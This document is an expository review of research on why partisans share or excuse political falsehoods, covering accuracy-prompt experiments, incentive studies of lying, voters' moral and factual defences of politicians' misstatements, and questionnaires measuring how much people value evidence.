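Accuracy reminders should have the least effect on people who put loyalty first, so it matters whether these reminders work on strong partisans. In 2022, a group led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden wrote in a letter to a journal that the reminders had little to no effect on Republicans. His earlier replication with Roozenbeek and Freeman had found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not significant.

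The two camps then analysed the same data together. Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, combined 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants in total, and analysed them in 70 ways. Accuracy reminders improved Republicans' sharing discernment in every analysis. Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, reports that the reminders reduced sharing of false headlines by between 3.3% and 14.6% among Republicans and between 7.6% and 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis.

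In half of the analyses, the reminders worked significantly better on Democrats. Those analyses included the tests that van der Linden's side had considered critical, in which people rated a single headline. Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether the difference was real. But the claim that reminders do nothing for Republicans now looks wrong.

But most Republicans and Democrats are not especially committed partisans. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) calls the replications somewhat mixed and cites a study in which accuracy reminders had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. It suggests that reminders may work less well on people who often think misinformation is accurate. If so, some committed partisans may ignore a reminder because they believe the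 story, like the confused person in the model, rather than because they are indifferent to the truth.

### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

By far the largest tests delivered accuracy reminders as advertisements. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by Facebook's owner, Meta, on 33 million American users. Over three weeks, Meta replaced about three ordinary adverts per person with reminders, such as a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first reminder reduced the share who posted any in the next hour by 2.6%. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

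On Twitter, an academic team tried more frequent reminders, showing people about three adverts a day for at least eight days. In three experiments with 75,763 users, most of whom had recently shared dubious content, sharing of such content fell by 3.7%. Only about 60% of targeted users saw any adverts; among those who did, the estimated fall was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaign or differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But a fourth experiment, on people who had not recently shared such content, found no benefit.

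These effects are about as large as those of ordinary online advertising, which people can easily scroll past without reading. They show that some people share false stories they would have held back if they had thought about accuracy, but not how many would hold them back after a reminder they couldn't miss.

### Hostility and approval

Some people may share falsehoods to hurt the other side or please their own. Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) found that people who disliked the other party more were more likely to share false news, and concluded that hostility was the main reason. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested this by changing how people felt about the other party. Participants played a money game with someone they believed supported that party. The partner was actually a computer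 program that gave them either $8 or nothing in each round.

Among 785 people who shared political news, those with a generous partner became a little less hostile. The drop was about as large as the rise in hostility between American partisans over six or seven years. But they were just as willing to share false headlines, though a larger drop in hostility might still affect that willingness.

An accuracy reminder in the same experiment raised discernment by 0.14 points on a six-point scale. That result disappeared both when the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run and when they used the broader sample they had originally planned, which included people who don't share political news.

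Wanting approval from one's own side may be a stronger motive. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023) studied more than 50,000 pairs of American Twitter users. When one member of a pair shared a false story and the other did not, the two became less likely to interact over time. People who refuse to pass on their friends' stories may therefore lose some of their friends' attention, which is the kind of penalty Kahan's theory requires. But these pairs may have interacted less for other reasons.

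People with strong moral views also seem hard to discourage from one-sided sharing. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* (2023) found that people were especially inclined to share news that suited their views, true or false, when they held extreme positions or saw the issue in moral terms. Warnings against doing so reduced this sharing only slightly.

### Paid to seem truthful

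Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found that using readers' ratings as a reward can make people less honest, though social media companies might hope for the opposite. He divided American social media users into senders and receivers and gave them political questions with two possible answers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than American citizens. Receivers first said how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the right answer, then chose whether to send a true or a false message, and receivers rated how likely the message was to be true.

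Thaler paid some senders according to these ratings. They sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than senders whose pay did not depend on the ratings, an increase of about a third. They told these extra lies when the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party. Even when two receivers had stated the same prior belief, senders paid by rating were 7 percentage points more likely to lie if the false answer suited the receiver's party than if the true answer did. The other senders did not tailor their messages in this way.

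Thaler explains this with a model in which a sender values honesty but also wants a high rating. Suppose she expects a Republican to rate a welcome message 100 and an unwelcome one 80. If each rating point is worth 0.4 units to her, she loses 8 units by telling an unwelcome truth. If honesty is worth 10 units to her, she tells the truth. If a rating point becomes worth 1 unit, she would lose 20 units by telling the same truth, so she lies, although she values honesty as much as before.

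Paid senders might also tell a Republican welcome lies because they think she expects messages to be slanted against Republicans and so will put more trust in a pro-Republican one, even if she has no wish to believe it. To rule this out, Thaler ran a second experiment based on his True News and Fake News design. Receivers rated messages from a computer, so they had no sender's motives to consider. Senders then chose one of the computer's two messages, and some earned money according to the rating a receiver had given it. Payment raised the rate of false messages by 8.5 points, and paid senders were 14.5 points more likely to lie when the lie suited the receiver's party. Most senders were also willing to pay to learn the receiver's party when the question was political, and they used the information to send more false messages.

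Inattention can't easily explain these lies, because senders had just read the right answer and had to choose whether to report it. The experiments on reminders mostly asked people what they would share, with no audience to please, so they may understate how often people knowingly put approval before accuracy. But Thaler's senders were playing a game with strangers for money, and more than a fifth of the messages were false even when lying earned nothing. People may be more careful about lying to friends who could find out. Thaler's receivers rated paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful, so the senders who told people what they wanted to hear lost no trust.

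## Excusing false statements by one's own politicians

Thaler's receivers could not check what the senders told them. Politicians, however, speak in public, where journalists and fact-checkers can contradict them, and many supporters stay loyal even after learning that a statement was false. Those supporters may have accurate beliefs, but they do not seem to insist that their own politicians tell the truth. Researchers have tried to find out whether they insist on it from the other side.

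### Corrections that change beliefs but not votes

*Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023) reviews the first experiments, which used false statements by Donald Trump. Swire and colleagues (2017) and Nyhan and colleagues (2020) showed people some of these statements along with corrections. Trump's supporters accepted the corrections, but they liked him as much as before and were just as likely to say they would vote for him.

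Later experiments varied how many of a politician's statements were false, starting with Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020). When most statements were false, people's support fell even for a politician they favoured, but only very slightly. Aird and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in Australia, but the effect was six times as large. Australians may care more about honesty, but the two studies also used different politicians, and opinions of Trump may be unusually hard to shift.

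Prike and colleagues ran experiments in Britain in spring 2020, when voters were divided by Brexit as well as by party. They chose four members of parliament, one for each combination of party and Brexit position: Jess Phillips (Labour, Remain), Kate Hoey (Labour, Leave), Nick Boles (Conservative, Remain) and Chris Grayling (Conservative, Leave). Each participant rated real statements by two of these politicians, reading a fact-check after each statement and then rating the statement again. Participants saw four false statements and either one or four true ones from each politician.

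In both experiments, with 248 and 222 people, belief in the false statements fell sharply, whichever side the politician was on. Voting intentions also fell, but only for politicians from the participant's own party, probably because the others had little support to lose. The drop was much larger than in the American study of Trump and Sanders. Politicians with four true statements did no better than those with one.

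The pattern was reversed for Brexit. In the second experiment, participants became less willing to vote for politicians on the other side of the Brexit debate, but no less willing to vote for those on their own side. Prike and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reacting to learning who disagreed with them, rather than applying a double standard, because they gave their first ratings before reading the biographies that mentioned Brexit.

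The result for parties is open to a similar doubt. Many participants probably knew little about Nick Boles at the start except that he was a Conservative. A biography and several statements gave them other reasons to like or dislike him, so his party would have mattered less. That would explain why people in the second experiment became slightly more willing to vote for politicians from the other party, which disapproval of falsehoods can't explain. Nobody read the statements without the fact-checks, so the experiments can't separate the effect of learning more about a politician from the effect of disapproving of his falsehoods.

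The falsehoods were also fairly minor. Hoey, for example, wrongly said that helicopter flights over London had increased a great deal. A Labour voter who accepts that correction and still votes for Hoey has not shown much indifference to truth. Voting intentions reflect everything a person thinks about a politician, so they are a poor guide to how that person judges a particular false statement.

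### Why a liar can seem authentic

Some supporters may not only tolerate a politician's lie but also see it as a protest against the elite. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) reports a survey of 402 Americans, including 186 Trump voters, eight days after the 2016 election. The researchers asked about Trump's claim that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to damage American manufacturing, and told all respondents that it was untrue. Most of the Trump voters agreed that the claim was false, but 62% of Trump voters rated Trump as highly authentic. Trump voters were also more likely than Clinton voters to see the claim as a protest against the elite.

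Hahl and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of lie. When Bill Clinton denied having an affair, the public could not easily check, and the lie could work only if people believed it. Someone who lies like this still depends on the rule that people should tell the truth. But a politician who says something that anyone can look up and find false breaks the rule openly. Voters who think the establishment governs for its own benefit may admire that, because a politician who makes himself unacceptable to the establishment is unlikely to be working for it.

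They tested the idea on 824 people, using an invented student election in which two candidates disagreed about banning alcohol on campus. A sham personality test randomly matched each participant to one of the candidates. The candidate who opposed the ban said that the research behind it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This was true in one version of the experiment, but in the other, participants had already read that the claim was false, and the candidate also accused the researchers of having a "radical feminist agenda".

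The researchers also varied whether participants had a grievance. In the first experiment, some participants read that the student leadership looked after itself and ignored students who needed help. In the second, some read that the college was siding with newcomers against its established traditions. The table shows how authentic the candidate seemed to participants who shared his supposed personality type, on a scale from 1 to 7.

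| Experiment | Honest candidate | Lying candidate |
|---|---|---|
| First, with a grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| First, without a grievance | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Second, with a grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Second, without a grievance | 4.72 | 3.68 |

People on the liar's side found him more authentic than an honest candidate only if they had a grievance. Without one, they found him less authentic. In the first experiment, the aggrieved participants who found him authentic still rated him slightly less considerate than the honest candidate (3.07 against 3.36). Clinton voters and Trump voters reacted in much the same way.

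These are large effects for a made-up election, but people who see a lying candidate as authentic and on their side may still wish he would stop lying.

### The facts and the message

The same three researchers and Ethan Poskanzer then asked voters directly how they justified real politicians' false statements. *When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of defending a falsehood. A voter shows factual flexibility if she treats the statement as better supported than it is. She shows moral flexibility if she relaxes, for her own side, the rule that politicians should stick to facts.

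The team ran six online surveys of more than 3,900 American voters between 2018 and 2023, as Minjae Kim writes in Civil Beat's *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (2024). Most of the statements in the surveys were by Trump, on subjects such as immigration, COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Another Republican statement came from the Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Two surveys also covered Democrats. One included the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's claim that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men, and the other included Joe Biden's claim that vaccinated people could not spread COVID-19.

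Each statement came with a note saying that independent fact-checkers had found it was not factual. According to Rice Business' *Flexible Morals*, participants then answered three questions:

- Did the politician base the statement on objective evidence or on subjective impressions?
- Was the statement true?
- Was it more important for the statement to rest on objective evidence, or "to send the right message about American priorities"?

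Trump posted that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" had joined a migrant caravan heading for the border. A supporter showing factual flexibility would say that Trump had evidence for this. One showing moral flexibility could admit that Trump had none, but say that the warning about the border mattered more.

Trump's supporters rated his statements an average of 3.65 out of 7 for being based on evidence, 0.9 points higher than other people did. (MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation* gives a slightly different average, 3.96, and gap, 1.15.) For being true, supporters rated the statements an average of 5.2 and everyone else 2.2, a gap about three times as wide as the one for evidence.

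Kim and colleagues take this to mean that voters recognise a "truth" separate from the facts, and some voters surely do. But a person can also believe a claim is factually true while admitting that the politician had no good evidence for it. Someone might think there probably were criminals in the caravan and also that Trump was guessing. She would give the same two answers as someone who thought the claim was false but stood for something important.

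The third question avoids this problem because it is about the standard itself. Republicans tended to judge Trump's statements by their message, while Democrats tended to judge them by the evidence. The pattern reversed for statements by Democrats. For Ocasio-Cortez's claim about the police, the two parties' average answers were 1.4 points apart on a seven-point scale, with Democrats more inclined to judge it by its message. Overall, the shift was slightly stronger among Republicans. Zuckerman Sivan told Rice Business that these answers helped predict who supported the false statements, beyond what factual flexibility could predict.

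One Biden voter wrote that it was more important for Biden to appeal to patriotism, and that most people knew no vaccine could completely stop the disease from spreading. The second point implies that nobody was really deceived, and a person who believes this may still object strongly to lies that fool people. But some listeners probably did take Biden at his word, and they may have visited elderly relatives because of it.

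Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen was an exception. In 2021, people who had voted for him in 2016 tended to tell the researchers that the claim was based on evidence. Poskanzer suggests in University of Colorado Boulder's *Facts ignored* that this was because Trump had presented it as fact. Even here, how much people valued factual accuracy depended on their partisan ties. But many of his voters seem to have believed this claim, the most consequential of the falsehoods, and so didn't need to excuse it.

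In *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements*, Davis lists the limits the researchers acknowledge. The samples did not represent the country, the measure of moral flexibility was new, and the surveys covered only divisive false statements by party politicians. The fact-checkers' note may also have pushed people towards the moral defence, because loyal supporters who have been told that a statement isn't factual have little left to defend except its message.

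### Lies about policy and lies about oneself

Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, found that the subject of a falsehood makes a large difference to whether supporters excuse it. Supporters therefore don't excuse falsehoods simply because the speaker is on their side.

Their participants read a realistic but invented newspaper page about Steve Wooley, a state politician in New Mexico whom the newspaper had caught making a false statement. Some read that he was a Democrat and others that he was a Republican. They said how likely it was that the statement was true and how likely it was that Wooley believed it. They also said whether he was justified in making it, regardless of their earlier answers.

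The first two questions cover two common excuses a supporter might make, that the newspaper was wrong or that Wooley had made an honest mistake. People used both excuses more for their own side. Galak and Critcher therefore adjusted for these answers statistically, to estimate how justified the statement would seem to liberals and conservatives who agreed about what had happened. Their scale runs from −3 (not at all justifiable) to +3 (very much justifiable).

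| Falsehoods about policy | Rated by his own side | Rated by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| First studies, Republican politician | −0.13 | −0.94 |
| First studies, Democratic politician | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| Second studies, Republican politician | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| Second studies, Democratic politician | −0.92 | −1.38 |

The first studies, with 1,839 participants, covered immigration, the minimum wage and school vouchers. The second, with 746, covered guns and affirmative action. Both sides were more lenient towards their own politician, but after the adjustment they were close to neutral about his falsehood or mildly against it.

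In the second set of studies, some participants instead read that Wooley had invented a detail about his past to suggest a personal connection to the issue. The two sides' ratings of this falsehood did not differ significantly. In a later study, people were also less lenient about falsehoods meant to stop eligible citizens from voting, even though such falsehoods could help their party win.

Galak and Critcher think that a falsehood about policy reassures supporters that the politician is loyal to the cause. In a study of 713 people, they asked how much Democrats and Republicans could each trust Wooley. Liberals and conservatives agreed that his own party could trust him more. Participants who saw a big difference in trust tended to judge his falsehood along party lines, while those who thought both parties could trust him about equally showed no clear partisan bias. This fits the theory,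 but the researchers did not vary trust, and they measured it after participants had judged the falsehood.

A simpler possible explanation is that people forgive falsehoods about policy because they take them for honest mistakes. A politician is much more likely to be mistaken about how the minimum wage affects unemployment than about his own youth. When participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Wooley believed what he said, their ratings were about 1.7 points higher for policy falsehoods than for personal ones. Galak and Critcher adjusted for these ratings too, but a single survey question can't capture everything a person thinks about someone's intentions, so some of the remaining leniency could still come from giving him the benefit of the doubt.

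In all the studies that included these questions, the average participant thought the statement was false but leaned towards thinking that Wooley believed it. When people seem to excuse a lie, they may therefore often be excusing what they see as a mistake, while still caring whether the politician is sincere.

### Honesty as accuracy and honesty as sincerity

Psychologists call these two standards fact-speaking and belief-speaking. In fact-speaking, honesty means being accurate about the evidence, while in belief-speaking it means sincerely saying what one believes. A politician who repeats a false rumour that he believes is honest only by the second standard. Politicians use both. Democrats' tweets, for instance, tended towards belief-speaking about social justice and fact-speaking about climate change, according to *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications*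 (2022).

Huttunen and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*, tested whether changing the standard people use to judge honesty changes what they will tolerate. They ran four experiments, three in the UK and one in the US, with 1,537 people. Participants read a description of someone who judges honesty either by sincerity or by accuracy, and were asked to answer every question from that person's point of view.

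They then read about an invented politician, Mr Smith. He told the truth in some versions and lied in others, for example by using fabricated data to support changes to parliament. He also either respected democratic norms or broke them by being dishonest, inciting violence and trying to expand his power. Participants said how acceptable they found each of these three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Experiments in which the sincerity view raised tolerance | Share of variation explained |
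|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | All four | 3% to 8% |
| Expanding his power | All four | 5% to 8% |
| Inciting violence | Three of four | 4% to 5% |

The shares leave out variation that other parts of the design explained, and by the usual conventions these are small to medium effects. In the fourth experiment, which recruited equal numbers of people from the left and the right, the accuracy view lowered average tolerance of the three behaviours by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among left-wing participants and by 0.35 among right-wing ones. When Huttunen and Lewandowsky analysed the right-wing participants alone, only the effect on tolerance of expanding power was statistically significant. They conclude that the method works across the political spectrum, but the evidence that it lowers tolerance of dishonesty on the right is weak.

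The researchers excluded people who said they had not adopted the view they were given, about 11% of those recruited. This could have distorted the comparison if the people who refused to think like a belief-speaker were also the least tolerant of lying, but the conclusions were the same with everyone included. In the first experiment, people were given the view they already held, so it can't show that the view caused the tolerance. In the other three, the researchers assigned the view at random.

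The description of Mr Smith creates a more serious problem, because it always matched the assigned view. Participants who judged by sincerity read about a man who speaks his mind whatever the evidence, and those who judged by accuracy read about a man who sticks to verifiable facts. The two groups therefore differed in both the standard they applied and the politician they had in mind. Either difference could have affected their answers, and we can't tell from the experiments which one did.

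It is also unclear whether the experiments measured participants' own tolerance for false statements. Participants answered as someone else, so they may have reported what they thought a person who values sincerity would accept. Huttunen and Lewandowsky argue that people know both standards well and can switch between them when asked, but don't claim to have changed anyone's deeper beliefs about honesty. Their argument is plausible, since most people have at some time forgiven a friend who was wrong but sincere.

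In two experiments, people who took the sincerity view rated Mr Smith as slightly less honest than the others did, and in the other two there was no clear difference. So they became more willing to accept dishonesty without becoming more convinced that he was honest. They were rather like the aggrieved voters studied by Hahl and colleagues, who admired a candidate they thought inconsiderate.

Participants had no reason to be loyal to Mr Smith, so the experiments don't show how party affects the choice of standard. Party may matter a great deal when the politician is real. Huttunen and Lewandowsky cite a poll taken after the UK Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament in 2019, in which 73% of Labour voters thought he should resign, compared with 22% of Conservative voters. Kim and colleagues found that people choose the standard that suits their politician,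 and Huttunen and Lewandowsky found that people are more tolerant when they adopt the laxer standard, but neither set of studies tested both steps together.

### Valuing truth less, or wanting something else more

A voter can hate lying and still vote for a politician who lies, because she thinks the other party's policies would do more harm than his lies. She may also believe that the other candidate lies just as often, in which case honesty gives her no reason to switch, however much she values it.

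People's answers to Kim and colleagues' question can change even if they value factual accuracy as much as before, because the question asks them to compare it with something else. Moral flexibility therefore may not be the stronger evidence against her that it seems to be, since people's standard itself need not change. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a Republican and a Democrat both think it is worth 5 units for a politician's statement to be factual. The message about border security in Trump's post about the caravan is worth 8 units to the Republican and −8 to the Democrat. Asked which matters more, the Republican chooses the message and the Democrat chooses the evidence. If Biden then makes a false statement whose message is worth 8 to the Democrat and −8 to the Republican, they swap answers.

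Their answers make both look hypocritical, although each has valued facts at 5 units throughout. The survey shows that many partisans will trade accuracy for a message they like, but it can't show that they value accuracy less when their own side is speaking. Kim doesn't think such trades are always wrong, and in Civil Beat compares them to telling children that Santa Claus exists. The objection is that public debate, unlike Christmas, depends on facts, and parties that set facts aside for their own politicians will struggle to agree on them.

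The student election experiment supports the idea that other concerns outweigh truth. Hahl and colleagues assigned the grievance at random, so the aggrieved participants must have started out valuing truth about as much as the others. Yet after reading a few sentences about an unfair system, they found the liar more authentic. It seems more likely that those sentences gave them something else to care about than that they weakened a lifelong commitment to honesty.

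It is less clear what outweighs accuracy when people excuse these falsehoods. People forgive lies that serve their party's programme, but in a supplementary study, Galak and Critcher found no support for the idea that they do so because they expect the lies to help pass a law or win an election. Supporters seem to value the loyalty that a falsehood reveals more than anything it might achieve.

Supporters who put up with a falsehood only because it shows loyalty should prefer a true statement that shows the same loyalty. The student election comes closest to testing this, because the honest candidate also opposed the ban and criticised the research. Aggrieved participants found him less authentic than the liar, which suggests that breaking the rules was part of the attraction. But the liar also insulted the researchers, and no participant saw a candidate who lied without insulting them, so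 the study can't separate the appeal of the lie from that of the insult.

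## Measuring how much people say they value evidence and truth

Experiments on excuses can't show how much voters value truth, because loyalty also affects the answers. Some psychologists therefore ask people directly how much evidence matters to them. Scores on these questions help predict who believes conspiracy theories and other false claims, but they seem much worse at predicting who will stay fair when a fact hurts their own side.

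### The questionnaires

Several questionnaires build on actively open-minded thinking, the psychologist Jonathan Baron's term for looking for reasons one might be wrong and giving them fair weight. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) measured it with seven statements, which people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some statements express the opposite of open-mindedness, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. For example, a rating of 2 for "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" counts as a 6.

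Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) wrote a narrower scale of eight statements, mainly about whether beliefs should change with the evidence. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) measured whether people see rationality as a moral duty and, separately, how important they find it. They separated the two because someone can value logic, as they might value physical fitness, without thinking badly of people who lack it.

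Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, used three four-statement scales to measure how much people trust their intuition about facts, how strongly they think beliefs need evidence, and how strongly they think politics determines what counts as true. Respondents rated the statements from 1 to 9 in one survey and from 1 to 5 in another.

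| Scale | Example of a statement | Agreement suggests that a person values evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" | Less |
| Beliefs should change with evidence | Some beliefs are too important to give up, however good the case against them | Less |
| Rationality as a moral duty | It is immoral to keep a belief when there is substantial evidence against it | More |
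| Faith in intuition for facts | "I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not" | Less |
| Need for evidence | "A hunch needs to be confirmed with data" | More |
| Truth is political | "Facts are dictated by those in power" | Less |

(The statements without quotation marks are paraphrases.)

Huttunen and Lewandowsky used a longer questionnaire, the 21-item Epistemic-Evidence Intuition Scale, in three of their experiments on Mr Smith. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers combine the answers into one score. A high score means a person prefers evidence to intuition as a guide to truth.

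A single score can fail to distinguish someone who strongly trusts both her gut and the data from someone who trusts neither. If half the statements favour intuition and half favour evidence, both people score in the middle. Garrett and Weeks avoid this by scoring trust in intuition and trust in evidence separately.

### What the scores predict

In October 2016, Garrett and Weeks asked 630 Americans about seven conspiracy theories. About 46% leaned towards believing that an organised conspiracy killed John F. Kennedy, and 15% that a film studio staged the moon landings. Faith in intuition was an especially important predictor of belief in these theories. In a second survey that year, people placed their own views between a true and a false statement on climate change, vaccines and autism, Muslims' views on violence, and Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Those who saw truth as political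 tended to accept more falsehoods, while those who thought beliefs needed evidence tended to be more accurate. The scales measuring these attitudes improved predictions even when combined with established predictors such as education, party and ideology.

Some of this may be circular. A person who doubts human-caused climate change because she thinks scientists are politically biased will naturally agree that "Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics". Her answer then reflects her reason for doubting climate science and may have little to do with how she treats evidence in general. Respondents also gave their factual beliefs first, so some may have fitted their answers about evidence to what they had just said.

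People who think carefully about knowledge might also agree with the same statement. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* describes a theory in which children first treat knowledge as certain and later as a matter of differing opinion. Some people eventually come to see knowledge as combining objective and subjective elements. Someone with this last view could agree that politics shapes science, because governments choose what to fund, and still trust a well-run trial. A newer scale measures relativism more directly. *Understanding experiential and subjective truth*, which reports four studies with 1,587 people, distinguishes believing that one can feel what is true from believing that one's own version of truth is as good as anyone else's.

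Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues found similar links in three studies with 1,692 people. Those who thought beliefs should follow evidence were less likely to believe in conspiracy theories or extrasensory perception, and more likely to accept that humans are warming the climate. The scale predicted beliefs better among Democrats than among Republicans, so a given score may not mean quite the same thing in both parties.

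Changing one word in a questionnaire can affect the results. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak reported in 2019 that their questionnaire had exaggerated the link between religion and closed-mindedness. When asked about revising "beliefs", religious people seem to have thought of their faith, while others thought of ordinary opinions. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues asked about "beliefs" in their first study and "opinions" in the other two.

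Self-reports can also predict how well people tell true claims from false ones. *The Comprehensive Thinking Styles Questionnaire* (2021) condensed 15 existing measures into one. The resulting questionnaire was generally better than the Cognitive Reflection Test at predicting whether people could tell true news about vaccination from false news, even though that test has right answers and the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of themselves. One possible reason is that resisting falsehoods takes the will to think as well as the skill. Two later studies measured how much people value rationality. In the first, analytic thinkers were more sceptical of conspiracy theories and paranormal claims only if they valued rationality highly. The second study repeated the result for paranormal claims but not for conspiracy theories.

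The best evidence that these answers reflect more than a flattering self-image is behavioural. Haran, Ritov and Mellers asked participants to estimate uncertain quantities, and in some tasks let them decide how much information to collect first. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking collected more, which helped make their estimates more accurate. But the estimates had no bearing on any group the participants belonged to, so they had no reason to stop early out of loyalty.

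Scores for preferring evidence to intuition have been more weakly linked to political judgements. In Huttunen and Lewandowsky's experiments, people with higher scores were less willing to let Mr Smith expand his power, but the scores explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in willingness. They were significantly related to tolerance of his dishonesty in only one of the three experiments. This was a demanding test of the scale, though, because participants answered from an assigned point of view, which should have reduced the influence of their own values.

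### Open-minded in general, biased in particular

Stanovich has raised a more serious objection, that people who endorse open-mindedness in general often favour their own side as much as anyone else does. In 2007, he and Richard West reported two experiments in which more than 1,400 university students rated factual claims related to their own sex, smoking, drinking or religion. Smokers, for instance, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Stanovich and West measured bias as the difference between such groups' ratings. This bias was about as large among students who described themselves as open-minded thinkers as among the rest, and not much smaller among those with greater cognitive ability.

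In a 2021 book, Stanovich argues that this kind of bias is not a stable trait like intelligence. The same person can be fair about one subject and very unfair about another, depending on how strongly she feels about each. If so, a questionnaire about beliefs in general would be a poor guide to how she treats evidence about her party.

Some of the gap in these experiments may have come from different priors, a problem familiar from research on partisans. Smokers may have read different things about smoke, or known more smokers who stayed healthy, and we'd expect open-minded people to have different priors too. Stanovich and West showed that endorsing open-mindedness doesn't stop people from disagreeing along group lines, but they didn't show that the open-minded students treated new evidence unfairly.

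A questionnaire could also measure commitment to truth perfectly and still fail to predict bias. In the model of the voter choosing between truth and loyalty, suppose two women each think their party's claim has a 20% chance of being true.

| Voter | Value of truth for its own sake | Advantage of the truthful answer | Value of loyalty | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party activist | 20 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 15 | Party line |
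| Occasional voter | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 5 | Truth |

The numbers in this example are invented. The activist values truth twice as much, and an accurate questionnaire would record that, but she gives the false answer because loyalty matters even more to her. Stanovich's objection therefore counts against using the scores to predict bias, but it doesn't show that people misreport how much they value truth.

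Questions about political disagreement itself may predict impartiality better than questions about general open-mindedness. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* presents an 18-item scale of receptiveness to opposing views. People who scored high were more willing to read or hear the views of senators from the other party, and their minds wandered less during a speech they disagreed with. They also judged policy arguments for and against their own position more impartially. Stanovich thinks general open-mindedness fails to predict a similar kind of impartiality. However, receptive people may hold weaker opinions, which would make it easier for them to be impartial.

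### When people think loyalty should shape belief

All these researchers treat following the evidence as the ideal, and most theories of bias assume that people share this ideal. On this view, people try to find the truth but fail because they lack skill, attention or self-knowledge. The psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo tested whether people hold that ideal.

In three studies published in 2021, participants judged what other people ought to believe when morality and evidence conflicted. For example, someone might have good evidence that a friend has committed a crime but feel that a good friend would believe she is innocent. Participants often thought moral reasons could justify a belief that an impartial look at the evidence did not support.

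Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people demanded less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally bad one. People also sometimes treated a belief's moral goodness as a reason to hold it, whatever the evidence, and so recommended poorly supported beliefs to others.

People can demand less evidence for some beliefs than for others and still care about accuracy. Suppose wrongly thinking a friend guilty is four times as bad as wrongly thinking her innocent. It then makes sense to conclude that she is guilty only if the probability of guilt is above 80%. Someone who puts it at 70% can admit that the evidence points to guilt and still decline to condemn her. But someone who puts it at 95% and thinks they ought to believe she is innocent anyway has knowingly set accuracy aside.

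Participants may have been thinking about how a friend should behave. "Believe in her" can mean "stand by her", which requires no opinion about the crime. Cusimano and Lombrozo's later experiments, published in 2023, make this explanation harder to defend because people judged their own beliefs. They felt justified in believing morally desirable things even when they thought they lacked the evidence. When they reasoned in a morally biased way, they recognised that morality had influenced them and still considered their reasoning ideal.

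Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants had little of the illusion of objectivity that Kunda describes when it came to their morally motivated beliefs. Accuracy reminders and lessons in statistics would do little for such people, because a reminder helps only those who agree that they should have been thinking about accuracy. Someone would first have to convince these people that accuracy should come before loyalty in the case at hand.

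Their view also explains how someone can sincerely say on a questionnaire that she values evidence, yet ignore evidence about her party. She may accept the general rule but think it has exceptions. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues' statement about beliefs too important to give up comes close to measuring this, but an average over eight statements would largely hide a single exception.

Loyalty to a friend differs from loyalty to a party, though, and few people would openly say that a good Democrat should believe false unemployment figures. Cusimano and Lombrozo's findings most plausibly apply to party politics when partisans see an issue in moral terms. The voters studied by Kim and colleagues, who thought a politician's message mattered more than his evidence, made a similar exception for politicians' statements. Cusimano and Lombrozo's results suggest that some would also make this exception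 for their own beliefs.

### How open people think their rivals are

Many people assume that their opponents don't care about evidence. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 69% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats called supporters of the other party closed-minded. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts* (2019), a poll of 1,032 American adults, found that only 14% thought voters in general always or often based their decisions on facts.

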